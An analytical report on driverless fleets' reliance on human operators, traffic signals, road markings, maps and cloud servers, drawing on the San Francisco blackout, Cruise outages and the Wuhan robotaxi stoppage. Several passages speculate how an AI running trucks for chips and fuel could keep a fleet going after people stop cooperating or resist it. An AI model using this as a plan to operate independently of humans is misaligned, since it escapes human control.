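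At about 5 PM, requests rose well above their usual level. The agents took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark junctions on streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and told the cars to park or return to a depot. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Most of the crossings went well. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the filing also reports 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more, nearly two for every car that entered the area. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and someone had to go and retrieve it after the rest.

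The 1,593 stops are hard to interpret. The commission's definition covers only stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it can't always tell afterwards whether the help was necessary. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. Outsiders can't compare them with a normal Saturday, because Waymo keeps the stoppage data in its quarterly reports confidential. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, objects that without this data nobody can tell how long a stalled car holds up a bus or an ambulance.

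Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, told a public hearing that her dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that evening. Emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Fast Company later reviewed hundreds of pages of city records. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of that investigation, reports that six Waymos blocked one junction and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. It also reports that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that a fire crew heading to the burning substation lost several minutes freeing another Waymo.

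Waymo says it knows of only two cars that first responders had to switch off and move. This doesn't contradict the city's account, since a car can delay an ambulance even if responders don't have to move it. The 40-minute figure is less certain than the count of 31 calls because it comes from a summary of a magazine's reading of the records.

### Too many requests, or no phone network?

Many early reports gave a different reason for the stoppages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out both traffic signals and cellular networks, and that experts suspected the cars had lost touch with their remote staff. By the time of the hearing, CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* stated as fact that the 5G network had died and the cars had lost contact with their base.

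Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention lost cellular service. The Waymo manager who testified at the hearing gave the same explanation. Even the CBS report says further down that the system was "simply overwhelmed".

The details mostly support Waymo's explanation. The company recorded a surge in requests at 5 PM, which would hardly have been possible if the cars had been unable to send any. An hour later it was able to tell the cars to park, and nearly all the long stops ended without anybody visiting the car.

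But patchy coverage could have made things worse. Cell sites often have backup batteries that last a few hours, so some could have failed in the late afternoon after working normally since lunchtime. Waymo could probably settle the question by publishing how many of the 829 cars lost their connection and for how long.

CBS also reports "63 cars stopped in intersections, awaiting human commands", but 63 is probably the number of cars that people had to retrieve. If over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on, at most 63 ended in a retrieval. GSMinfo similarly says that people had to remove about 60 cars. According to the filing, the retrievals include cars that had parked out of the way of traffic. The number of cars that stopped in intersections could be much higher than 63, because a car that blocked an intersection for ten minutes and then drove off wouldn't count as a retrieval.

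### How 70 agents could fall behind

Waymo hasn't said how many requests its agents received, so any calculation of the backlog needs assumptions. Suppose 70 agents were on duty, all of them were free to help San Francisco, and each request took 30 seconds. They could answer 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars were in the area at once and each sent a request every two minutes, about 415 requests would arrive every minute, about three times as many as the agents could handle. If only one car in ten sent requests at that rate, about 41 would arrive every minute, and the agents would be idle most of the time.

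At 415 requests a minute, the queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. If agents answered 140 requests a minute across 829 cars, each car would get an answer about every six minutes. It would drive for two of those minutes and stand still for the other four, so about 550 cars would be stationary at any moment, even with every agent constantly busy.

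The tipping point is roughly one car in three. Until then, extra requests mostly use up the agents' idle time, and drivers behind the cars would notice little. After that, each extra request makes other cars wait longer. This could be why the fleet seemed fine for five hours and then got into serious trouble within an hour.

The true rate was probably far below 415 a minute, though. Even if the fleet made all 7,000 crossings before the service stopped, it averaged only about 20 a minute. If every crossing had needed an agent, 70 agents taking 30 seconds each should have coped easily.

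So at least one of the assumptions must be too generous to the agents. The crossings may have been unevenly spread. If half of them fell in the last hour, there would have been about 60 a minute. At that rate, the agents would have fallen behind if each request took more than 70 seconds. It may well have taken that long to judge a junction full of pedestrians and impatient drivers after dark. The sun set just before 5 PM that day, which might also help explain why the requests surged two hours after PG&E says the outage peaked. The 70 agents also had to look after Waymo's cars in every other city.

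Another possibility is that Waymo answered the requests in an unhelpful order. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If six cars are stopped in a line, answering the fourth doesn't help until the first one moves, and by then the fourth may have to send another request. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that handling the queue poorly could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He was speculating, and wrote most of the piece before Waymo mentioned a backlog, but his suggestion fits what the company later said.

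Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail. The extra agents would help with a surge like this one, but they would have nothing to do on most days and would be no use if the phone network failed or they stopped coming to work. Waymo has mostly worked to reduce the number of questions instead, which avoids these problems.

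### A repair that still depends on outside information

Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they worked well in smaller outages. Since the blackout, it has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

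A driverless car at a dark traffic signal may be unable to tell whether the signal has failed or its cameras are missing something, such as a lamp hidden by glare. If the car is notified that the whole district has lost power, a failed signal becomes the more likely explanation.

But this information comes from outside the car. A person or an automated system has to detect the blackout and work out which streets it covers, and a data link has to deliver the result to the cars. If the phone network fails before the message arrives, the cars will have as little information about the outage as they did in December 2025.

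Waymo doesn't say whether a person or a program marks the region. A program could probably do it, because the cars report where the signals are out. A car could even do a simpler version by itself, by treating the fourth dark signal in a row as part of the same power cut. This would give up some of the caution the requests were meant to provide, but it would work without people or a phone network.

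San Francisco has had at least one power cut since then. In July 2026, nearly 7,000 customers lost electricity and Waymo paused its service for an hour, according to Byoviral's *Waymo says San Francisco service has resumed after one-hour pause* (2026), an automated digest of local headlines. That outage was about a twentieth the size of the December one. Waymo may have paused because it doesn't yet trust the repair, or just because it didn't want to upset the city again.

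Waymo has also become quicker to stop in bad weather. On 18 November 2026, it suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 AM, on a day when its cars blocked at least two flooded streets, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The following Monday it stopped at 4 AM, before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This is probably good for the city, but it makes the repair harder to assess, because the cars are no longer driving in the conditions that would test it.

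### When Cruise lost touch with its cars

Cruise's robotaxis had much clearer connection failures in 2022, without any power cut. On the evening of 18 May, the company lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Its staff couldn't see where the cars were, talk to the passengers or use the system that let them steer stopped cars to the side of the road. On the night of 28 June, nearly 60 cars stopped over a 90-minute period after losing their connection to a Cruise server. As many as 20 of them jammed part of the city centre.

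WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) takes these details from internal documents and messages. An anonymous employee also told the state regulator that Cruise lost contact with its cars "with regularity", and that staff sometimes needed a tow truck to recover them. A Cruise spokesperson said the cars in the May incident had been able to move over using fallback systems, while the internal documents describe them as stopped in the street. Both accounts could be true if the cars moved over only after a delay. Cruise didn't answer questions about the other incidents.

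*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a further case from 2023, in which about 10 robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and couldn't clear the narrow streets. This case is harder to use because the paper names neither the operator nor the cause. The paper also points out that engineers designed the minimal risk condition to prevent collisions, so that condition doesn't guarantee that a stopped vehicle will be out of the way. That limitation applies to all of these incidents.

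Smith wants the J3016 standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice, in a way that a human driver would not, may really be a Level 3 system. On that view, the remote agent does the job of the person in a Level 3 car who must be ready to take over.

The cars could still drive after losing the server. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the CBS reporter that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without cellular service. California requires operators to certify that each driverless car has a two-way link to a remote employee, so an operator has both a legal and a technical reason to stop a car that has no such link.

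### How long a fleet would last

In San Francisco, the fleet worked normally for about five hours after the first traffic signals went dark, and its service ended after about six. Measured from PG&E's starting time for the outage, these figures are about four and five hours.

Waymo chose to suspend service while nearly all of its cars could still drive. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, says he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately. An operator less concerned about blocking ambulances could have continued with a slower and less reliable service.

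But Waymo's agents were working the whole time. The 829 cars crossed an average of eight or nine dark signals each that day. If one crossing in ten had needed confirmation and nobody had been there to give it, roughly half of the cars would have been stuck by the end of the day, with others stuck behind them. The one in ten is a guess, but the calculation shows how much worse it is to lose the signals and the advice together than to lose the advice alone. In normal traffic, with Cruise's request rate and one request in 100 leaving a car stuck, it would take two days for half the cars to stop.

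If a fleet's cars are designed to stop when they lose their connection, the fleet would stop within minutes of the phone network going down. Cars that can drive without a connection would keep going until they met something they couldn't handle or ran out of charge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some of Waymo's cars ran out of charge in San Francisco over the 4 July weekend in 2026.

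Koopman called the December blackout "just a shot across the bow". An earthquake could knock out power, traffic signals and cellular service at once. Unlike in December, an operator might then have no way to tell its cars to park, so what the cars do without instructions would matter a great deal.

### What traffic signals are for

All of these times assume busy streets. A traffic signal determines who goes first and also lets a junction carry more traffic, because a whole line of vehicles can cross without each one stopping.

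Suppose two streets with one lane in each direction meet at a signal that gives opposite lanes a green light together. If a car can cross every two seconds in each lane with a green light, the junction can handle nearly 60 cars a minute, allowing for the pauses when the lights change. If the signal goes dark and one car crosses every three seconds, counting all four lanes, the junction can handle only 20. The queues would then grow by 20 cars a minute if 40 arrived every minute, but if 10 arrived there would be hardly any queue, and each driver would lose a few seconds.

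These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a dark signal can cause gridlock on a Saturday before Christmas and barely matter on a quiet street. One Waymo passenger told Fortune (2025) that his car had kept moving during the blackout while in a less busy part of the city. We would expect this, but it is only one ride, and we don't know how many dark signals the car encountered.

With no human traffic, trucks that coordinated by radio would hardly need traffic signals. Short-range radio would work without a phone network, and the trucks could cross intersections faster than they do with signals, because none would have to wait at a red light when nothing was coming the other way.

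The blackout suggests that this coordination wouldn't happen automatically, because robotaxis in San Francisco blocked each other even though they belonged to the same company and ran the same software. Smith points out that such a jam may be hard to untangle if the operator treats every car as independent. Somebody would therefore have to write and test software that manages the vehicles as a group, ideally before the people who could do it had gone.

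The software's rules for broken signals would also need to change. A signal stuck on red could be worse than a dark one, because the car may not detect the fault. Human drivers usually lose patience after a few minutes and edge across. A driverless car needs a rule for when to do the same, which could be very simple on a road with no people.

If people stopped cooperating but kept driving, the fleet would face conditions much closer to those in San Francisco on the night of the blackout. Unlike then, no police officers would direct traffic at the main junctions, and no technicians would restore the signals the next day. The cars would have to negotiate with human drivers at every busy crossing, and some of those drivers might have worked out that a robotaxi will always give way.

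## Roads, lane markings and maps

Roads take years to wear out, whereas traffic signals go dark as soon as their power fails. A driverless truck needs a road that can carry its weight, but it also relies on painted lines, signs and its stored map. A fleet could therefore become unable to use a route because the road has decayed, or because the road has changed and no longer matches the map.

### How a vehicle finds its lane

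A camera can pick out a painted line because the line is brighter than the pavement around it. The software fits a curve to the line on each side and steers between the two. American highway lanes are usually about 3.7 metres wide and a heavy truck about 2.6, so a centred truck has roughly half a metre to spare on each side.

A vehicle with a high-definition (HD) map can also find its lane from other objects, even if the lane markings have worn away. Suppose the map shows a lamp post nine metres to the right of the lane's left-hand line. If the lidar measures the post seven metres to the right of the car's centre, the car's centre is two metres from the line, roughly in the middle of the lane. Measuring several objects also gives the car's heading and its position along the road. Don Burnette, the founder of the driverless truck company Kodiak, explains in Inside GNSS's *Kodiak Robotics relies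 on lightweight mapping for autonomous truck PNT* that motion sensors track how far the vehicle has moved and turned between measurements.

The Star Tribune reports that robotaxis can track their position on snow-covered roads, unlike lane-assist systems that rely on white and yellow paint. It attributes this to "more precise geofencing", which presumably means matching sensor data against a map.

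The map also holds information that the sensors might miss. Waymo (2020) gives the example of a junction where the map shows a stop sign on the crossing street. If another car is approaching that sign too fast to stop, the Waymo car can react early. In San Francisco, the map includes bus zones where it can be illegal to pass a stopped bus at more than 10 mph.

If a road crew has moved the lane, the car can still use the lamp post to calculate its position correctly, but its map shows the old layout, so it has to detect the new paint, cones or signs. Cars don't always do this correctly. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some Waymo cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

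### Tests on worn and wet markings

Most tests of how well cameras detect lane markings use ordinary cars with lane keeping assist, which helps the driver stay in the lane. These cars have no HD map to fall back on, so a driverless fleet should do better on the same worn road.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, analysed recordings from real roads. On fairly straight roads with clear lines, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the lane's centre. On a pale road with white lines, one car drifted 0.4 metres to the right, then 0.8 metres to the left as a large truck passed on the left. A heavy truck that drifted that far would have crossed the line. The researchers compared failures with normal driving and found that the strongest single factors were faded lines, low contrast between line and pavement,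 and sharp curves.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 car models from the same collection. A separate windscreen camera recorded how confident its own software was about the lane lines. The table gives the share of seconds in which that confidence was low. It also gives the odds of low confidence compared with the odds on clear markings, adjusted for speed, traffic, lighting and other conditions.

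| Markings | Low confidence | Adjusted odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8% of seconds | 1 |
| Faded | 13% | 1.31 (0.79–2.19) |
| Low contrast | 18% | 1.31 (0.98–1.75) |
| Hidden from view | 24% | 0.82 (0.34–2.00) |

None of the adjusted differences is statistically significant, although the raw shares appear to decline steadily. Low confidence was far more common at low speeds, so slow streets may explain part of the pattern. The sample also comes from a set of recordings chosen because lane keeping was difficult. Even so, the camera's software was reasonably confident 87% of the time on faded lines. But highway departments were still maintaining those roads, so we can't tell from this result how a camera would do after ten years without repainting.

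A driverless truck also needs to detect when it has lost the lines, because nobody on board will. Yang and colleagues checked whether the cars' dashboards showed this. In half of the periods when the separate camera had low confidence for at least two seconds, the dashboard never showed that the car had lost the lane. The share was 50% for Toyota, 54% for Hyundai and 10% for Honda. The Honda figure comes from a single model, but it suggests that better self-monitoring is possible. The separate camera may also have been wrong some of the time, so some of the cars may still have been detecting the lane when their dashboards showed no loss.

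Rain at night makes lane markings especially hard for both cameras and people to see. Road paint contains material that reflects headlights back towards the vehicle, but a layer of water bends the light so that much of it goes elsewhere, as *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (2019) explains.

Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Seeing the road in low visibility conditions* concludes from track tests that a marking needs a reflectivity of at least 50 millicandelas per square metre per lux to be adequately visible on a wet night. A marking that starts at 200 takes four years on average to fall to that level. If it loses the same fraction each year, its reflectivity halves every two years and would be down to 25 after six. The line would probably still be visible on a dry afternoon, so if nobody repainted the roads, a fleet would first become unable to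 drive on wet nights. A fleet with good maps might still be able to drive then.

### What road authorities now ask for

American road authorities have begun to adapt road markings to cameras. The institute's Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) tested camera systems for Minnesota's transport department in cars including a Ford, a Tesla and Toyotas, on a closed course and on open roads in Texas and Minnesota. *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* gives their recommendations on line width, the gaps between dashes, brightness, contrast and maintenance.

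The federal manual on traffic signs, signals and markings now has a part on automated vehicles, and states have adopted that part in their own versions. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026) recommends dotted lines that continue the road's edge past entrance and exit ramps, chevrons in the wedge between an exit and the main road, and dark borders or similar contrast for markings on pale pavement. Raised reflective studs should supplement paint, not replace it. TxDOT, the Texas transport department, says in its manual that widening lines from the four-inch minimum to six inches can help both human drivers and automation.

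Several of these recommendations address failures seen in the tests. Contrast markings address the white-on-white problem, and dotted extensions address drifting at ramps. Wang and colleagues found that a Hyundai drifted 0.4 metres at a merge when the line on its right changed. A Ford stayed centred at a similar spot, apparently because its software followed the line that continued. This suggests that a software change can sometimes make the dotted extensions unnecessary.

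The manuals present all this as guidance, so an agency can choose not to follow it. A road that follows the guidance needs more paint, which crews have to renew.

### How a map gets corrected

If a road crew turns one of two lanes into a bus lane, the first Waymo car to arrive detects the change by comparing its sensor data with its stored map. It can then reroute itself and report the change to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet.

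The car also uploads the data Waymo needs to correct the map permanently. Waymo's mapping team sometimes checks the change before the company shares it with the fleet. Waymo said in 2020 that it had automated most of this process, but it didn't say how many changes people still checked.

*Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows how software can compare a stored map with the road, using a golf cart on a campus. As the cart drives, its software predicts the lines and edges in an area of 30 by 60 metres around it. The software combines overlapping predictions on a grid of half-metre squares. It then divides the stored map into cells of 30 by 30 metres and scores how well the predictions match each cell. If a score falls below a threshold, the software flags the cell, and a mapping tool overlays the new lines on the old map. The paper describes the update as semi-automated.

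One car's report may be wrong, because a parked lorry or a shadow can look like a change to the road. HERE sells maps to carmakers, and its *How location reasoning helps AI agents make reliable real-world decisions* says that the company's software assigns more confidence to a change as more cars report it. In its example, a construction crew hung a second sign below an existing one to divert trucks, and HERE detected the change, corrected the map and began distributing it in under 24 hours. HERE says that most of its updates need no human intervention, but correcting one sign quickly doesn't show how it handles a rebuilt junction.

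Fleet size, the subject of *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026), affects how quickly cars can map a sign accurately. If each car misjudges the sign's position by about a metre, and the errors are independent, the average of 25 passes is off by about 20 centimetres. A large robotaxi fleet might collect 25 passes in a morning, while a truck company that uses the road once a day would need almost a month. More passes wouldn't help if every car had the same badly calibrated camera.

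Research still finds gaps in the automation. The same paper says that updating systems have trouble with detection errors and with combining data from different kinds of sensor. *SceneEdited* (2025) says that methods are very limited for updating the layer of an HD map that stores the road's three-dimensional shape. That layer contains the lamp posts and buildings a car may use to find its position.

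By 2026, software does nearly all the detecting and distributing of map changes, and probably most of the correcting. People check an undisclosed share of the changes. Aurora's claim about its mapping is consistent with this.

If a fleet lost the people who check its maps, it might suffer little harm for a long time. In a hypothetical city with 10,000 junctions, 100 might change each month. If software could correct the map for 95 of those without help, five more junctions would be wrong on the map each month, or 60 after a year. The cars could avoid most of them.

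The estimate assumes that road crews keep working. If they stopped, hardly anybody would move a lane or open a new junction, so the map would become outdated much more slowly. Fallen trees and washed-out roads would then cause most of the mismatches, and they could block trucks even if the map were correct. People resisting the fleet could still repaint lines or move signs, and a system that updates the map after enough cars report a change might add those changes too.

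### Driving with less map, or none

Some companies claim to need much less mapping. Duvallet, in *Kodiak AI sparse maps*, argues that HD maps suit robotaxis better than trucks. A robotaxi can take another street while somebody updates the map, but the highway may be a truck's only way to its destination. Highways also have fewer buildings and kerbs to match against the map, and construction often changes their layout.

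Kodiak's maps therefore contain only lane boundaries, how the lanes connect, and facts such as speed limits. They take up a few kilobytes per mile, and the company sends updates to its trucks almost every day. Its ordinary trucks collect the data. Duvallet says HD maps, by contrast, need special vehicles and a team that checks every map by hand. Waymo and Aurora describe a much more automated process, so Duvallet's description may be out of date or a little unfair to competitors. If Kodiak's map is wrong, the software gives priority to the sensors and builds a temporary map good enough for the truck to continue.

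According to Kodiak AI's *Navigating construction*, a truck that meets a new work zone can drive "using lane markings instead of maps". This makes it less dependent on maps but more dependent on the markings being there. A truck with an HD map can cope with missing paint if the layout hasn't changed, while Kodiak's truck can handle a new layout if the paint is good. Paint and maps can therefore back each other up, because a truck that could use both would lose its way only where the paint was gone and the map was wrong.

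Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, go further and say they don't need HD maps at all. If that is true of Tesla's robotaxis, driving without them is possible, at least in some places. It would be more useful to know what the system loses without an HD map. A good test would send the same vehicles down the same roads with and without the map, and count how often they got stuck or needed help in each case. Kodiak's post doesn't make this comparison. It cites deliveries in which nobody had to take over from the system, which shows that sparse maps can work but not that they work better.

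*RTMap* (2025) claims less for live sensors alone, saying that a vehicle in an unmapped area can manage "basic autonomy", such as keeping to the centre of a lane and braking in an emergency. It proposes that vehicles build a map during their first trips and improve it with each later one, and tests this method on public datasets.

If that worked reliably on real roads, the choice between maps and no maps would matter less, because a fleet depends on people for its maps only if people have to make or check them. A fleet that mapped roads as it drove would need no mapping staff, although it would still need a cautious way to drive each road for the first time.

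### How fast the roads would decay

Kröger and Brettin list floods, landslides, objects on the road, poor markings and heavy dirt among the reasons for an automated car to stop itself. A landslide would stop any vehicle, but a human driver can usually manage on a dirty road with poor markings. The table separates the two kinds of problem. Only the time given for markings comes from the studies above. The others are rough estimates based on ordinary highway practice, and the climate could change them a lot.

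| Problem | Time until serious trouble | Any truck | Extra trouble for a driverless truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris and fallen trees | Days to weeks | Has to go around or wait | May need advice before using the shoulder |
| Snow and floods | The first bad storm | Slow or stuck | Can't see the lines, may misjudge the water |
| Worn markings | About four years | Slower on wet nights | May lose its lane without a good map |
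| Outdated map | Months to years | Little effect | May stop or choose the wrong lane |
| Broken pavement | Potholes after one winter, long stretches in 5–15 years | Slower, with more damaged tyres | Little |
| Failing bridges | A few early failures, most after decades | Can't cross | Little |

Both human drivers and driverless cars can misjudge floods. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). An empty car had encountered a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), but it was still developing a full remedy when it filed the recall. The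 water would have closed that road to a careful human driver too, so the defect was the cars' failure to recognise that the road was blocked.

Repairing roads is much less automated than detecting damage, and city crews still have to fill potholes. Waymo's cars now find potholes as they drive and pass the locations to cities through the navigation app Waze, as Fox News' *Waymo teams up with Waze to spot potholes faster* describes.

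Pavement would last longer if there were fewer trucks. Engineers usually estimate that damage rises with about the fourth power of the weight on an axle, so doubling the weight does 16 times the damage. Cars do almost no damage. If a few hundred driverless trucks had a freeway to themselves, water, frost and blocked drains would probably destroy it before they did. Markings would also last longer without snowploughs and millions of tyres scraping over them.

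American engineers usually design new bridges to last 75 years, assuming they are maintained. A route is usable only if all of its bridges are standing. Suppose a 1,000-mile route crosses 500 bridges and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing in any year. The route would have about a 1 in 10 chance of losing a bridge each year, and about an even chance of losing at least one within seven years. The risk would rise as the bridges aged without repairs. Without inspections, a weak bridge might go unnoticed until it gave way under a truck.

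### A few routes, and machines to clear them

A fleet may not need every road. The driverless network that Aurora announced in February 2026 connects Dallas with Houston and Laredo, and Fort Worth with El Paso and Phoenix. It covers roughly 1,700 miles of highway, while the United States has more than four million miles of public road. An AI moving chips and fuel might manage with a network of similar size.

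Even a small road network would need clearing. If something blocked each 100 miles of highway once a month on average, the 240 miles from Dallas to Houston would typically stay open for about 12 days, and the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix for only three. Trucks could get around many of these blockages. Many Texas freeways have smaller roads alongside them, and if people had stopped driving, trucks could also use the opposite carriageway if their software allowed it.

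The whole network would have about 17 blockages a month. One driverless truck with a plough blade for every 100 miles would be enough to reach nearly all of them within an hour or two. Clearing them would be harder, because the machines would have to saw up large trees, drag away overturned trucks and refill washed-out embankments, as well as push branches off the road.

If the machines cleared 95% of the blockages, the low end of Lee's range for specialised machines, they would fail to clear one about every five weeks. At 99%, the high end, they would fail about every six months. Each failure might close a route permanently unless the trucks could get around it, whereas a human crew would eventually bring a bigger crane. A network that lasts for years therefore needs either machines that can handle the rare, awkward jobs or enough alternative roads to bypass the blockages they can't clear.

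Lane markings are an easier problem. A machine could repaint 1,700 miles of them, but that might not be necessary. Trucks need to stay within half a metre of the lane's centre mainly because other vehicles are beside them. On a road with no human traffic, they could drive more slowly, keep further apart and rely on the map. Vehicles built for rough ground, like some military ones, could leave the road where the pavement is broken.

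As with the Los Angeles traffic signals, people resisting could do damage much faster than normal wear does. A dozen of them with chainsaws could cause a month's worth of blockages in one night, in places with no detour.

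## Cloud services, dispatch and retraining

A data centre sends a robotaxi its bookings, charging times, map corrections and driving software updates. The car's own computers do the second-by-second driving, so it should still be able to steer and brake if the data centre fails. But on the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis belonging to Baidu, the Chinese internet company, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. A lost connection to Baidu's servers is the most common explanation, though neither Baidu nor the authorities had confirmed it by early September.

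### What runs in the vehicle and what runs outside

Perception, planning and braking run on board the car because waiting for a server to reply would take too long. A server is better for tasks that involve the whole fleet, such as choosing which of 50 nearby cars should collect a passenger, because a single car has no data on where the others are.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in a research design partly tested on real vehicles. The vehicle runs several perception models at once and ignores any model that disagrees strongly with the rest. If it detects an object unlike anything in its training data, it switches to a simpler method that groups lidar points into clusters and fits basic shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a car or a cylinder for a pedestrian. None of this needs a connection. A remote control centre monitors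 the fleet, and a person there handles problems a vehicle can't solve alone.

Commercial fleets use more outside services than this. The table shows what a vehicle could do without each service if its designers had prepared for the loss. Without that preparation, the vehicle might stop.

| Outside service | What it does | What the vehicle could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trip assignment | Matches passengers or loads with vehicles | Finish the current trip, then wait or follow a stored timetable |
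| Routing | Chooses roads using traffic data from the whole fleet | Work out a route from the stored map, but drive into more jams |
| Charging schedule | Spreads vehicles across the chargers | Go to the nearest charger and perhaps queue |
| Health monitoring | Compares vehicles to detect wear early | Detect its own sudden faults, but miss some slow ones |
| Software updates | Sends new versions | Keep running the last version |
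| Log-in and certificates | Prove that vehicles and servers are genuine | Continue until the log-in or certificate expires |

Losing trip assignment would disrupt robotaxis much more than trucks. A robotaxi would have no way to locate its next passenger, but a truck could store a standing order to carry whatever is on its trailer from Dallas to Houston, come back and repeat. The truck would keep running even with an empty trailer, which would be wasteful.

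Cars could lose access to working servers if their security certificates expired. A certificate is a small file that a computer uses to prove its identity. Suppose each car's certificate lasts 90 days and the car renews it after 60. If the renewal server failed, all the cars would keep their access for 30 days, then lose it one by one until day 90 of the outage. The operator could issue certificates that last ten years, but a thief who copied one could then impersonate a car for much longer.

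### The stoppage in Wuhan

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had its largest fleet in Wuhan. Police began receiving calls about stopped cars at 8:57 PM, according to Zhang (2026) in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Videos showed cars on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them. Some showed drivers hitting the cars from behind. Police reported no injuries.

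The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* describes a passenger whose car stopped after turning a corner. The passenger read on the screen that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff should arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and got out alone.

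Another passenger, Lu Guanggu, was in a car that stopped on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road, with trucks passing on both sides. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and after about half an hour an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue" (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). The car drove itself to the shoulder at about 10 PM, nearly two hours after it had stopped. Police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11 PM, according to a Hong Kong report, HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) mentions a passenger who called customer service more than 20 times before anybody answered.

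The number of stopped cars is approximate. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* traces the figure of at least 100 to a traffic police officer in a news video. A later Chinese commentary, Shuzhi Yanjiushe's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100.

Reports also disagree about the size of the fleet. Bloomberg put it at about 400, according to Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* gives more than 1,000. If 100 cars stopped, that was about a quarter of the fleet by the first figure and less than a tenth by the second. Many of the others may have been parked or charging, or the fault may have affected only some of the cars.

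### No official cause

Police said on 1 April that a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system failure", a term that could cover many different causes. The next day, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish their findings. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reported that Apollo Go still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

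Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's back-end system than had a driving software failure. Shuzhi Yanjiushe states as fact that a lost cloud connection triggered a minimal-risk stop, but names no source. Industry insiders told The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet whose report HK01 relays, that they suspected an automatic safety check that stops the car when something unexpected happens. Both explanations could be right, because a lost connection might trigger such a check.

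The passengers' accounts fit a server problem fairly well. Lu's car later drove to the shoulder by itself, so its driving system must have been working by then. At least one passenger reached customer service from inside a car, which suggests that the phone network was working too, unless the SOS button used a separate connection. But a faulty software update could also have stopped many cars on the same evening, and the message about a driving system malfunction would fit that explanation slightly better.

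The cars may not have stopped at the same time, either. HK01 describes a passenger whose car showed warnings from the start of the trip and drove for more than ten minutes before stopping. If Lu's times are right, his car stopped more than half an hour before the first call to the police. Baidu's logs would show whether the cars lost their connection before they stopped, and would probably settle the matter.

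Whatever the cause, stopping in the middle lane of a ring road was a poor way to reach a minimal risk condition. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over. Lu said his car pulled over only after the SOS system responded, so it may have been waiting for a remote instruction it didn't technically need.

Cruise's failure of June 2022 is better evidence of what losing a server can do, because internal company documents show that the server connection was lost. An operator can reduce the risk by running the same service in two data centres, so that one takes over if the other loses power. This doesn't help if both run the same faulty program. Several operators might also rent computers from the same large cloud company and lose their services together.

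### China's freeze on new permits

The stoppage affected companies whose cars had kept running. In early April, China's industry ministry and two other agencies called in officials from cities with driverless trials and told them to check their local operators, according to Sing Tao Headline's account of Bloomberg's reporting. China also stopped issuing new permits. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that companies could not add driverless vehicles to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities.

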